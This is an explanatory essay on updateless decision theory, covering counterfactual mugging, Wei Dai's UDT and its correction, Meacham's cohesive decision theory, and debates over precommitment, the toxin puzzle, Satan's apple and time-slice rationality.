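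*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) argues that choosing policies is more powerful than updating. An agent who chooses policies can always adopt the policy of doing what an updater would do, but an updater can't always do what the best policy prescribes. Choosing a policy is therefore never worse than updating when judged by the prior, though an updater will reply that she no longer holds that prior.

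### Counterfactual mugging

The updater's reply is strongest in a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement when the predictor announces that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

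| Policy | Heads | Tails | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Gains $10,000 | Loses $100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | Nothing | Nothing | $0 |

If the predictor is infallible, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If she makes mistakes equally often about payers and refusers, paying is still the better policy as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

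But the coin has landed tails, and the agent is certain that paying will cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so she should refuse according to both CDT and EDT. In the sum over observations, her willingness to pay after tails raises only her payoff after heads, which she has now ruled out. The hitchhiker's life was saved because she is someone who pays, but an agent who pays the mugger gets nothing in return, either before or after paying.

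Nesov rules out several reasons that might make paying look sensible. The agent will not meet the predictor again, and she could not have committed herself beforehand because she learned of the deal only after the toss. He also specifies that the coin landed tails in practically all the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in, so she can't justify paying by supposing that another version of her collects the $10,000.

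One of Nesov's readers compared the case to a neighbour who buys a lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out. The ticket costs $100 and has an even chance of winning $10,000. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Some readers thought you would owe him the $100 and should pay the predictor for the same reason. Others answered that you have a continuing relationship with your neighbour, which would explain why paying him seems right. He also might have handed over the winnings even to someone who would not have repaid him. The analogy probably appeals to people because of ordinary fairness, and the same may be true of the hitchhiker's case.

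Another reader imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of them, and that p is her prior probability of meeting No-mega. Being willing to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and being unwilling is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. When she meets the first predictor, she knows she has not met No-mega, but an updateless agent still uses her prior p. Her decision therefore depends on which prior she uses, and choosing one is difficult in itself.

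If the agent could commit herself in advance, when she would be willing to do so would depend on whether she followed CDT or EDT. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential decision theorist would commit to paying if asked at any time before she learned how the coin had landed, assuming that she regards her choice as strong evidence about the prediction. A causal decision theorist would commit only if asked before the predictor had gathered the information used to make the prediction. After that, committing could not cause the $10,000 to be paid, even if nobody had yet looked at the coin.

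### Dai's algorithm and its correction

Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) with artificial agents in mind. He represents the agent as a program, S, which receives an input, X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns its decision, Y. The world is a larger program that runs S at one or more points. Since the designer may not know which program the world is, S has a list of candidates and a utility function defined over the ways they might run.

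When S receives X, it considers the possible outputs one by one. For each Y, it works out how the candidate worlds would run if S returned Y on input X. Any part of a world that runs S on X would receive Y. So would any part that runs a different program logically equivalent to S, and a predictor's model of S might be affected too. S can't be certain about all of these consequences, so Dai equips it with a "mathematical intuition", which assigns them probabilities. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

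Value of Y on input X = the sum, over every possible history E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here, a history E describes how all the candidate worlds run, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they run that way if S returns Y on input X. S returns the output with the highest value.

S never revises its probabilities for the candidate worlds in the light of X. If nothing in a candidate world depends on what S does with X, that world adds the same amount to the value of every output, and S can leave it out of the comparison. In ordinary cases, leaving out these worlds has the same effect as updating. Dai's example is an urn containing five red and five white balls, from which someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them. Before each draw, S must state a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. Of all the policies for turning past draws into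 predictions, the one that scores best on average is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. S therefore starts with 1/2, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and continues to give the same answers as Bayesian updating.

In counterfactual mugging, the same procedure makes S pay. Dai writes the case as a short program. On one side of the coin, the program runs S and deducts $100 if S pays. On the other, it runs the predictor's model of S and adds $10,000 if the model pays. Even when S's input shows that the coin landed on the losing side, the other half of the program still depends on S's answer, so S takes both halves into account.

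Dai acknowledges that he has not explained how the mathematical intuition works, or how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The first gap matters more here, because the rule has no definite content without an account of what would follow if S returned an output that it does not actually return.

In 2010 Dai found a flaw that this gap had helped to hide. In Dai's example, two copies of an agent are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

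Under the original algorithm, copy 1 might think that copy 2 would return whatever it returned, so it would get nothing either way. Or it might think that copy 2 would return the other option, in which case A and B both seem to be worth $10, and it breaks the tie by choosing A, say. But copy 2 reasons and breaks the tie in the same way, so it also chooses A and they both get nothing.

Dai's solution is to have the program choose all its answers together. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, begins by putting its input aside and considering every mapping f from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation,

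Value of f = the sum, over every possible history E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

The program finds the best mapping and then returns the output that this mapping assigns to its actual input. With two labels and two options, there are four mappings:

| Answer to label 1 | Answer to label 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same code and so choose the same mapping. Either mapping makes the copies give different answers.

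In an example from the wiki entry on UDT, someone tosses a coin, shows it to a single agent and offers her $10 or $20. She gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using the original algorithm might take the $10 because she believes that she would also have taken it in the other case, but an agent using UDT 1.1 always takes the $20.

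Some of Dai's readers replied, correctly, that the original algorithm could pass these tests if its mathematical intuition were good enough, since copy 1 might then infer that copy 2 will choose B. But in that case the intuition would already have solved the problem, and the algorithm would only output the solution. The correction depends on the copies having the same code and preferences, and Dai doubted that it could be extended to agents who differ in either.

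### Cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Christopher Meacham arrived at much the same rule independently. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), he proposes that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. His theory ranks "comprehensive strategies", which assign an act to every decision problem an agent could face. For a strategy σ and possible worlds w₁ to wₙ, the "cohesive expected utility" is

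C₀(w₁ : σ) × U₀(w₁) + … + C₀(wₙ : σ) × U₀(wₙ)

C₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon can stand for either evidential or causal supposition, so the theory has a version for each.

Cohesive decision theory resembles McClennen's resolute choice, but it doesn't require the agent to have formed a plan or to have special willpower or foresight. It assigns acts to decision problems, just as CDT and EDT do. Meacham also denies that it ignores what the agent has learned. Her current beliefs are part of the decision problem she faces, so a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs.

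Cohesive decision theory ignores how likely the agent is to carry out her strategy, which seems relevant. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go, even though she will probably fail to carry out the rest of the strategy. EDT tells her to stay at home because it takes her likely failure into account. An agent who can't rely on herself may do worse by following part of an ideal strategy than by planning around her weaknesses.

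Dai's theory differs from Meacham's mainly in what the agent supposes she is choosing. Dai's agent supposes she is choosing the output of a program wherever it or an equivalent program runs, while Meacham's agent chooses only her own acts. Meacham suggests extending his theory to rank global strategies, which assign a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. He says this allows coordination between different people as well as between one person's acts at different times. He presents the extension as a separate proposal, which an agent could reject while accepting cohesive decision theory.

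### Free information

If an agent chooses policies by the prior, free information can't make her worse off on average. Suppose her best option without looking is act a. If she looks, she can still adopt the policy of performing a whatever she sees, which has the same prior value. She can also adopt policies that respond to what she sees, so her best policy if she looks is at least as good as her best option without looking.

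An evidential decision theorist has no such guarantee, which is why she would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. With a blindfold on, an updateless agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing. If she can see, she can instead leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full and take it when the other box is empty, a policy worth $990,010. She would therefore pay up to $10 to have the blindfold removed.

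In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good offered a proof that an informed decision is always at least as good, in expectation, as an uninformed one. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false". Good's proof assumes that the probabilities of the possible states are the same whichever act the agent performs. The policy argument doesn't need this assumption, but it does require the agent to stick to her policy after looking, which an agent who updates may not do. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also doubt the theorem. They hold that it is rational to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is worthwhile only as a way of doing this.

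The policy argument assumes that doing *a* regardless of what one sees is worth as much as doing *a* without looking. This can be false if somebody else reacts to the looking itself. For example, if the predictor empties the box of anyone who removes her blindfold, no policy available after removing it is as good as keeping it on. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) makes this qualification, but maintains that a rational agent should otherwise never have to fear information.

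### Six theories

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the question of whether to update from the question of what varies with a choice. They draw each decision problem as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and they include the agent's policy as a variable that helps to determine her act. In this notation, CDT chooses the act d that maximises

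E[U | do(D = d), x]

This is the expected utility, given the observation x, if something outside the system set her act to d and left the causes of her act unchanged. Updateless CDT chooses the policy π that maximises

E[U | do(policy = π)]

The agent now chooses a policy and no longer conditions on x. MacDermott and colleagues point out that both changes are necessary. If she chose a policy while taking it as given that both transparent boxes were full, the policy could no longer affect their contents, and she would still take both.

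Removing the "do" from each formula gives the two versions of EDT, in which the agent treats her act or policy as evidence. The two versions of FDT keep the "do" but apply it to a different graph, whose arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. If two machines run the same program, changing the program's output in this graph changes what both machines do.

The resulting six theories give different answers in three cases: Newcomb's problem, its transparent version, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. For the transparent version, the table shows what each theory recommends to an agent who sees two full boxes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players have identical source code. Each would do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

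| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because its policy is one of the causes of the prediction, so a one-boxing policy causes the predictor to fill the box. It still defects against the twin, because the two players' policies come from the same source code but neither causes the other. An agent can therefore be updateless and still see no reason to cooperate with someone who reasons exactly as she does. EDT does cooperate with the twin, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin will cooperate too, but it takes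 both boxes when it can see that they are full.

The two motivations for departing from CDT are independent. Dynamic inconsistency is a reason to move from updateful theories to updateless ones, and the failure to cooperate with a twin is a reason to move from causal theories to evidential or functional ones. Whether a theory is updateless makes no difference in the twin case, because the players observe nothing before they choose. Either move is enough to produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so that problem is a poor guide to which motivation someone accepts.

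Updateless CDT one-boxes only if the agent's policy is a cause of the prediction, so its one-boxing is less secure than the table suggests. Meacham considers a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. No commitment the agent could have made would have affected the forecast, so the causal version of his theory takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who predicts an artificial agent's behavior by studying a copy of its original source code. They conclude that an updateless version of CDT would still pay, because its policy has no physical effect on the copy. To fix this, they appeal to a second idea in UDT, that an agent should treat its choice as determining the output of its algorithm everywhere.

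Dai's own theory is harder to assign to a row. The wiki entry describes UDT as treating consequences as EDT does. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT, partly because UDT and updateless EDT seem to differ on the smoking lesion. AlephNeil argues that UDT would recommend smoking, since the agent is supposed to be choosing her whole program and so can disregard any influence the lesion might have had on it. One of AlephNeil's readers thought this was cheating. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition, so the question of where UDT belongs has no firm answer. For practical purposes, MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and it doesn't require anyone to know what would happen if a program's output were different.

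### Who receives the gain

The researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in which updatelessness helps. In cases he calls "all-upside", the agent who decides without updating is herself better off for it. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what it forecast. If she treats the result as a known fact, she will take both boxes, whatever the forecast was. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her in detail, so it leaves out the million. If she instead chooses a policy without relying on the calculation, she takes one box, the predictor foresees that, and she gets the million.

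Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case. The gain goes to a version of the agent who saw the coin land heads, and the agent who is asked to pay no longer believes that this version exists. Whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. Demski thinks it possible to design a theory that succeeds in all-upside cases and still refuses to pay the mugger, but unlikely that any natural theory would pay the mugger and fail in all-upside cases. He suggests that an agent might want separate mechanisms for the two kinds of case, because success in all-upside cases is more objective, while mixed-upside cases require compromise.

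Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the gain goes to the woman who pays but reaches her before she decides.

In a slight variant of counterfactual mugging, a policy of always paying never loses money. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. A causal decision theorist who updates refuses, because what she would have done had the coin landed the other way is already settled, and she gets nothing. An evidential decision theorist may well pay, since paying after heads is evidence that she would have paid after tails. The updateless agent pays and ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so her advantage no longer depends on the probability she assigned to heads.

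## Should you do what you would have committed to doing?

Updateless theories recommend acts that look pointless by the time the agent performs them. The hitchhiker pays a driver who can no longer leave her in the desert, and the agent who sees two full boxes leaves $1,000 behind. One argument for these acts starts from something causal and evidential decision theorists accept, which is that both agents would have been glad to bind themselves in advance. It runs as follows:

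1. Beforehand, the agent's own theory recommends that she bind herself to a certain policy.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform that act without having bound oneself.
3. So she should follow the policy even if she never bound herself to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from precommitment. They add that binding yourself takes foresight and often resources, so an agent who predictably acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same benefits with less of both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a passage quoted by DiGiovanni, imagines the hitchhiker rigging a bomb to blow off her arm if she fails to pay. On the earlier figures, being someone who will pay is worth $979,010 to her, so she might well accept such a device. Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay.

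But the bomb makes a difference. While she is wearing it, paying saves her arm, so both CDT and EDT recommend paying. The argument has to show that paying is also rational for someone who isn't wearing a bomb and saves nothing by paying.

### Theories that recommend themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. If a causal decision theorist could choose which theory to follow in future, she would often choose one other than CDT. They take this as a sign that CDT is the wrong account of rational choice.

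Brian Skyrms raised the issue in 1982, and Meacham gives a precise version of it. He uses a theory to rank every comprehensive strategy by an agent's probabilities and utilities at some moment. The theory is self-recommending from her standpoint if the strategy that its followers actually carry out is among the best. Meacham doesn't expect a theory to pass this test from every standpoint. For example, an agent might know that a coin landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she bets. Given what she knows now, always betting on heads beats following EDT with a faulty memory, but that is no criticism of EDT. He therefore considers only agents who will update in the normal way, whose utilities will stay the same, and who are almost sure that they won't deviate from the theory.

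Even with these restrictions, EDT fails the test in the transparent Newcomb problem. Before seeing the boxes, an evidential decision theorist thinks it would be better news to be someone who always takes one box than someone who follows EDT. CDT fails the same test for a causal decision theorist on the Thursday before a brain scan. An updateless agent passes when judged by her prior, because her strategy is by definition the best one according to that prior.

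A decision theory can't be correct just because its followers would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a silly rule that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. If its followers had to choose between alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory, they would keep the alphabetical one.

It is also debatable whether a correct theory has to pass this test. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, success means checkmate, but a player does better by following maxims such as "rooks are worth more than bishops" than by thinking only about checkmate. Some utilitarians might likewise do less good if they learned that utilitarianism was true, for instance because others would come to see them as manipulative.

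The chess player needs maxims because she can't calculate far enough ahead, but the hitchhiker applies CDT without error and the driver still leaves her behind. The utilitarian whom others distrust is a closer parallel to the hitchhiker, since in both cases other people respond to what they think the agent is like. If it makes sense to say that utilitarianism could be true even though believing it does harm, a causal decision theorist can say something similar about CDT.

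### Intending to drink the toxin

The step from binding to acting is the most disputed part of the argument. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives a case in which it seems to fail. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 for intending to drink a toxin. The offer would be easy to exploit if you could bind yourself. You could hire someone to kill you unless you drank, or sign a contract to give all your money to your least favorite political party if you didn't. But the billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. You also can't reason from the record of past winners, as a one-boxer would, because you are the first person to receive the offer or, in another version, because past winners drank less often than past losers.

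You therefore have to form the intention unaided, which Kavka thinks is impossible or at least extremely difficult. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act, such as its consequences. On this view, you can't intend to do something just because the intention would be useful, just as you can't believe something just because the belief would be useful.

You have an excellent reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink. Kavka says that an agent in this position must give up the rationality of her act, the rationality of her intention, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can win without drinking. The argument from commitment assumes that an agent never faces this choice.

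A defender of the argument can reply that Kavka overlooks a reason to drink the toxin, which is that she would have committed to drinking it. Someone who thinks it rational to act on that reason can form the intention and collect the money. Her position is consistent, but it requires her to treat the merits of a past plan as a reason to make herself ill, and people who found that absurd before will probably still find it absurd.

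An updateless agent drinks the toxin in only some versions of the puzzle. The scanner detects her state of mind at midnight. If she could sincerely intend to drink then and change her mind the next morning, that would be her best policy, because she would get the money without getting sick. She drinks only if the scanner would have detected a willingness to reconsider.

Derek Parfit gave the name "rational irrationality" to cases in which it is rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his best-known example, which he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that what the man does under its influence is. Someone who takes this view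 of the hitchhiker can say that she should want to become a person who pays, but that paying is still a mistake.

The man needs the drug because he would give in if he were sober. If he would have refused anyway, and the robber could tell, he would have been just as safe without it. So the example doesn't show that refusing is irrational, but much else that he does while drugged may be, which shows that an act can come from a useful disposition without being rational. To defend the hitchhiker's payment, an updateless theorist needs to explain how it differs from such acts, for instance by arguing that the driver was responding to a forecast of the payment itself.

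### Satan's Apple

Many defenders of the standard theories think that an agent who would benefit from binding herself, but can't, is simply unlucky. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue for this with a case that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that he gets through them all. Eve wants as much apple as she can get, but she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces.

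In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to her, the next is worth 1/4, and so on. Expulsion is worth −10. Suppose she is sure that taking or refusing one piece neither affects what she does about the others nor is evidence about it. When Satan offers her a piece, if she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing this one won't save her. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking this one won't get her expelled. Either way she is better off taking it. The same is true of every piece, so she can foresee from the start that she will take them all and end up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

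If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first 100 pieces and no more, which is worth almost 1. There is no best commitment, because one more piece would always be slightly better, but any large number will do. The binding would have to be extremely secure. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later offer, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many pieces.

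Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve can't bind herself or influence her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they imagine that she instead follows the advice of an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Eve is expelled even though no adviser has given bad advice. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential decision theorist in the cubicle might refuse the piece, because this would be evidence that similar advisers were refusing theirs, but as causal decision theorists they don't regard that as a good reason.

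They also refuse to add a rule of rationality for whole sequences of choices. People make decisions one at a time, they argue, so someone who makes each decision rationally has met all the requirements of decision theory. But they allow that someone may be able to influence her later choices without binding herself. In one of their examples, Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins. If Fred could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him likely to win, he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, he can lose without having made an irrational choice.

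If this is right, an agent doesn't gain a reason to act as though she were bound just because binding would help her. It would also cast doubt on other arguments that a theory or preference is irrational because it leads to predictable losses. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, observe that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if no solution based on binding or on the process of deliberation works, money-pump arguments are invalid.

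It isn't clear how much we can learn about the hitchhiker's case from Eve's. Eve can defend each of her choices because no single piece gets her expelled, which is possible only because there are infinitely many pieces. The hitchhiker makes one choice in the city, and whether she lives depends on the driver's prediction of that choice.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises the defence into the "Binding Principle", according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He thinks the principle is false, and compares it with a defence of CDT that most decision theorists already reject.

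That defence concerns a case called Death in Damascus. Death has made a highly reliable forecast of whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will come for him in the forecast city. The man knows this, so whichever city he expects to choose, CDT favours the other. Some causal decision theorists have pointed out that this instability tends to disappear if he can let a random device choose for him. Meacham replies that this changes the problem. The device gives him extra options, including a 50% chance of survival if Death can't predict its result. Whether CDT's recommendation is good in that case is irrelevant to whether it is good when he has no device.

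Likewise, telling Eve that she would have been fine if she could have bound herself amounts to telling her that she would have been fine in a different situation. Meacham accepts that if every decision theory led unbound agents to disaster, the disaster wouldn't count against any particular one. But some theories avoid it. His own cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces, and McClennen's resolute choice requires her to stop if she has planned to.

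He gives another example, from Reed Richter, in which the man starts tired and thirsty in the desert, halfway between the two cities. He can reach either in an hour, and he has five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. The same happens on the way to Damascus. If he follows CDT, he wanders back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. A man who could bind himself would pick a city at the outset and rest there for those four hours.

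It seems odd to blame this on bad luck, since the man only has to keep walking. Meacham's criticism of the Binding Principle is persuasive. Still, a causal decision theorist can defend CDT without it by saying that the advice was right at every step and that nothing else matters. Whether that defence is adequate depends on whether we should judge a theory by the sequences of choices it leads to.

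### Earlier and later selves

A more radical defence denies that a person at different times is a single decision-maker. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* begins with Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists who disagree with one another at a conference do not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence while Frank has the same evidence all day, not because people have a special duty to agree with their earlier selves.

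Under his view, what you ought to believe or want now doesn't depend directly on what you believe or want at other times. Your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. His first argument uses puzzle cases about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller in New York, vaporises her, and creates two exact duplicates, in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. But we only need to know what evidence the Los Angeles duplicate has to work out what she ought to believe, so facts about identity over time can't be relevant. His second argument is that rationality means responding sensibly to your own perspective, which consists of your present state of mind. The past can affect that perspective only through the traces it has left in your mind.

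Hedden's paper is about belief, but DiGiovanni uses the same view to reject dynamic consistency as a requirement on action. In the transparent Newcomb problem, he treats the agent before she sees the boxes and the agent afterwards as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. Their choices may form a sequence that both consider worse than some other one. But neither chose the sequence, so neither has necessarily made a mistake. The earlier agent can still bind the later one if she has the means, or turn down an offer because she expects the later one to choose badly.

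The earlier agent can decide that she will take one box, but DiGiovanni argues that intending to do something is different from binding yourself to do it. If forming the intention fixes what happens later, there is nothing left to decide when the boxes are opened, and no need for an updateless theory. If it doesn't, the later agent is free to choose and has no obligation to carry out the intention. He compares this to endorsing a social norm, which doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

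People do often carry out their intentions. DiGiovanni says this is usually because nothing relevant has changed, or because the intention has made the act more attractive. If you have worked yourself up to go to the gym, going home may feel like a waste of that effort. If you have promised to keep a friend's secret, your conscience may make you want to keep it. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up so much that he would feel worse about taking two full boxes than about leaving one behind.

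He answers Carlsmith's question about the bomb with another story. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who cares about her daughter's survival as much as her daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it. But unlike in the original case, the driver didn't decide whether to rescue the hitchhiker by predicting how the person he now makes demands of would respond. If he had, the mother's refusal would look more like the hitchhiker's, and an updateless theorist could say that the mother should burn the money too.

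Updateless theorists can also object that the later agent wants the million as much as the earlier one does, and that taking one box is part of the policy that earns the most. DiGiovanni agrees that she wants the million, but replies that she already knows what the boxes contain and can't make the million more likely. He thinks the objection assumes updatelessness, because the policy earns the most only according to a prior that is uncertain about the contents.

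Meacham makes the opposite accusation in defending cohesive decision theory. Critics ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current probabilities, the critics are assuming that the standard theory is correct. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, someone who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current probabilities. Both accusations seem fair. Neither side has an argument here that would persuade someone who didn't already share its view of which probabilities matter.

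Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, tries to resolve the deadlock by asking how the agent came to be in her situation. He thinks a decision problem should come with a method for putting agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does under that method as a whole. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the method includes a prediction that could have left a box empty, so he evaluates policies using probabilities that allow for this. This is a reasonable way for an observer to compare policies, but it doesn't explain why the agent in front of the boxes should ignore what she can see when she ranks the policies.

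If Hedden is right, agents have no duty to obey their earlier selves, but an updateless theory doesn't have to include such a duty. Meacham suggests that the initial probabilities in his theory might be those an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. An agent could use these to rank policies at any moment, whatever she used to think and whether or not she is the same person as before. She would need some other justification for doing so, since she could no longer appeal to a commitment her earlier self would have wanted to make.

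The time-slice view also doesn't settle what else an agent should suppose would be different if she chose differently, so someone who accepts it could, for example, follow updateful FDT. The view therefore counts against updatelessness but not against cooperation between agents who reason alike.

DiGiovanni agrees that it may be useful to convince yourself of updatelessness before you meet a predictor, but he worries that people may overestimate what their intentions achieve. If someone could always have decided otherwise, a good predictor may not have treated her as committed. In that case, she loses by keeping a commitment that never benefited her.

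### When the prediction has already been made

The argument from commitment also assumes that the agent's own theory recommends binding herself, and whether CDT does so depends on the timing of the commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering a causal decision theorist a commitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which takes effect before the prediction, and a commitment not to smoke in the smoking lesion case, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She welcomes the first but has no interest in the second, because binding herself not to smoke would not improve her health. They conclude that a predictor and a lesion must differ in some relevant way.

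But once the predictor has made the forecast, she will reject the one-boxing commitment too, because she will see the forecast, like the lesion, as something she can't affect.

Now suppose that on Thursday she can rewrite her decision procedure however she likes. On Saturday she will play Newcomb's problem twice, against two predictors who are each right 99% of the time. One scanned her brain on Wednesday and the other will scan it on Friday.

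| Day of the scan | What CDT recommends on Thursday that she do on Saturday | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Friday | Take one box | $990,000 |

She therefore turns herself into an agent who takes one box if the scan came after her rewrite and both boxes if it came before. She no longer follows CDT, which would recommend taking both boxes in both games once Saturday came. Nor is she an updateless agent who treats her choice as settling what a predictor's model of her does, because such an agent would take one box in both. If she had been able to rewrite herself on Tuesday, she would have become an agent who won $990,000 on average from each predictor.

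If we start from CDT, the argument from commitment covers only some of the cases that updateless theorists care about. It covers the hitchhiker, because she first wishes she could bind herself before the driver has judged her, but not cases where no earlier self could have made the commitment, such as when the prediction was made before the agent was born. To extend the argument to those cases, its defenders would have to appeal to commitments that would have been good in principle but that CDT never recommended to anyone, and a causal decision theorist hasn't conceded anything about those.

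The argument goes further if the agent starts from EDT. An evidential decision theorist would bind herself on Thursday to taking one box in both games, because she hasn't yet seen what the boxes contain. For this reason, Meacham thinks the Binding Principle would do more for EDT than for CDT, even though causal decision theorists inspired it.

Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may be unable to carry out her best plan. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess took this position in 2004 and that James Joyce did in a 2015 conversation. The position is coherent because the scan took place between the plan and the act. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of action endorses.

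### Acts and dispositions

If the disagreement is partly over the word "rational", the two sides may be talking about different things. MacAskill points out that we can evaluate characters, motives, rules and ways of making decisions as well as acts. He proposes "global" expected utility theory, under which the right option of each kind is the one that maximises expected utility. In the causal version, the right act for the hitchhiker in the city is to keep her money, but the right sort of person for her to be is someone who would pay. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, whereas he thinks the act is irrational and the disposition that produces it is rational.

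MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure an agent should use to make decisions. If so, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which are standards for judging acts. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because that would depend on what the world was like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, it would be better to follow something else. No human could do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment, so the best procedure for us would consist largely of rules of thumb.

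Global CDT explains why paying the driver can seem both sensible and foolish, but when the hitchhiker is at the cash machine, it still implies that she should keep the money, while FDT implies that she should hand it over. If she has the disposition that global CDT recommends, she will pay, even though global CDT implies that paying is wrong. Global CDT also evaluates dispositions by what they cause, so a prediction made before the agent could have acquired a disposition doesn't count in that disposition's favour. On the Thursday between the two brain scans, the best disposition by this standard is therefore the one that depends on the date.

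In June 2026 another critic of FDT insisted that decision theory is about which acts are sensible at the time of choosing, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. The critic imagined a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and simulates what you would do later. You wake up only if the simulation shows that, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. The critic said that if being awake is worth far more to you than a leg, it would be good to be disposed to cut off your leg, but crazy to do it once you have been awake for thirty years.

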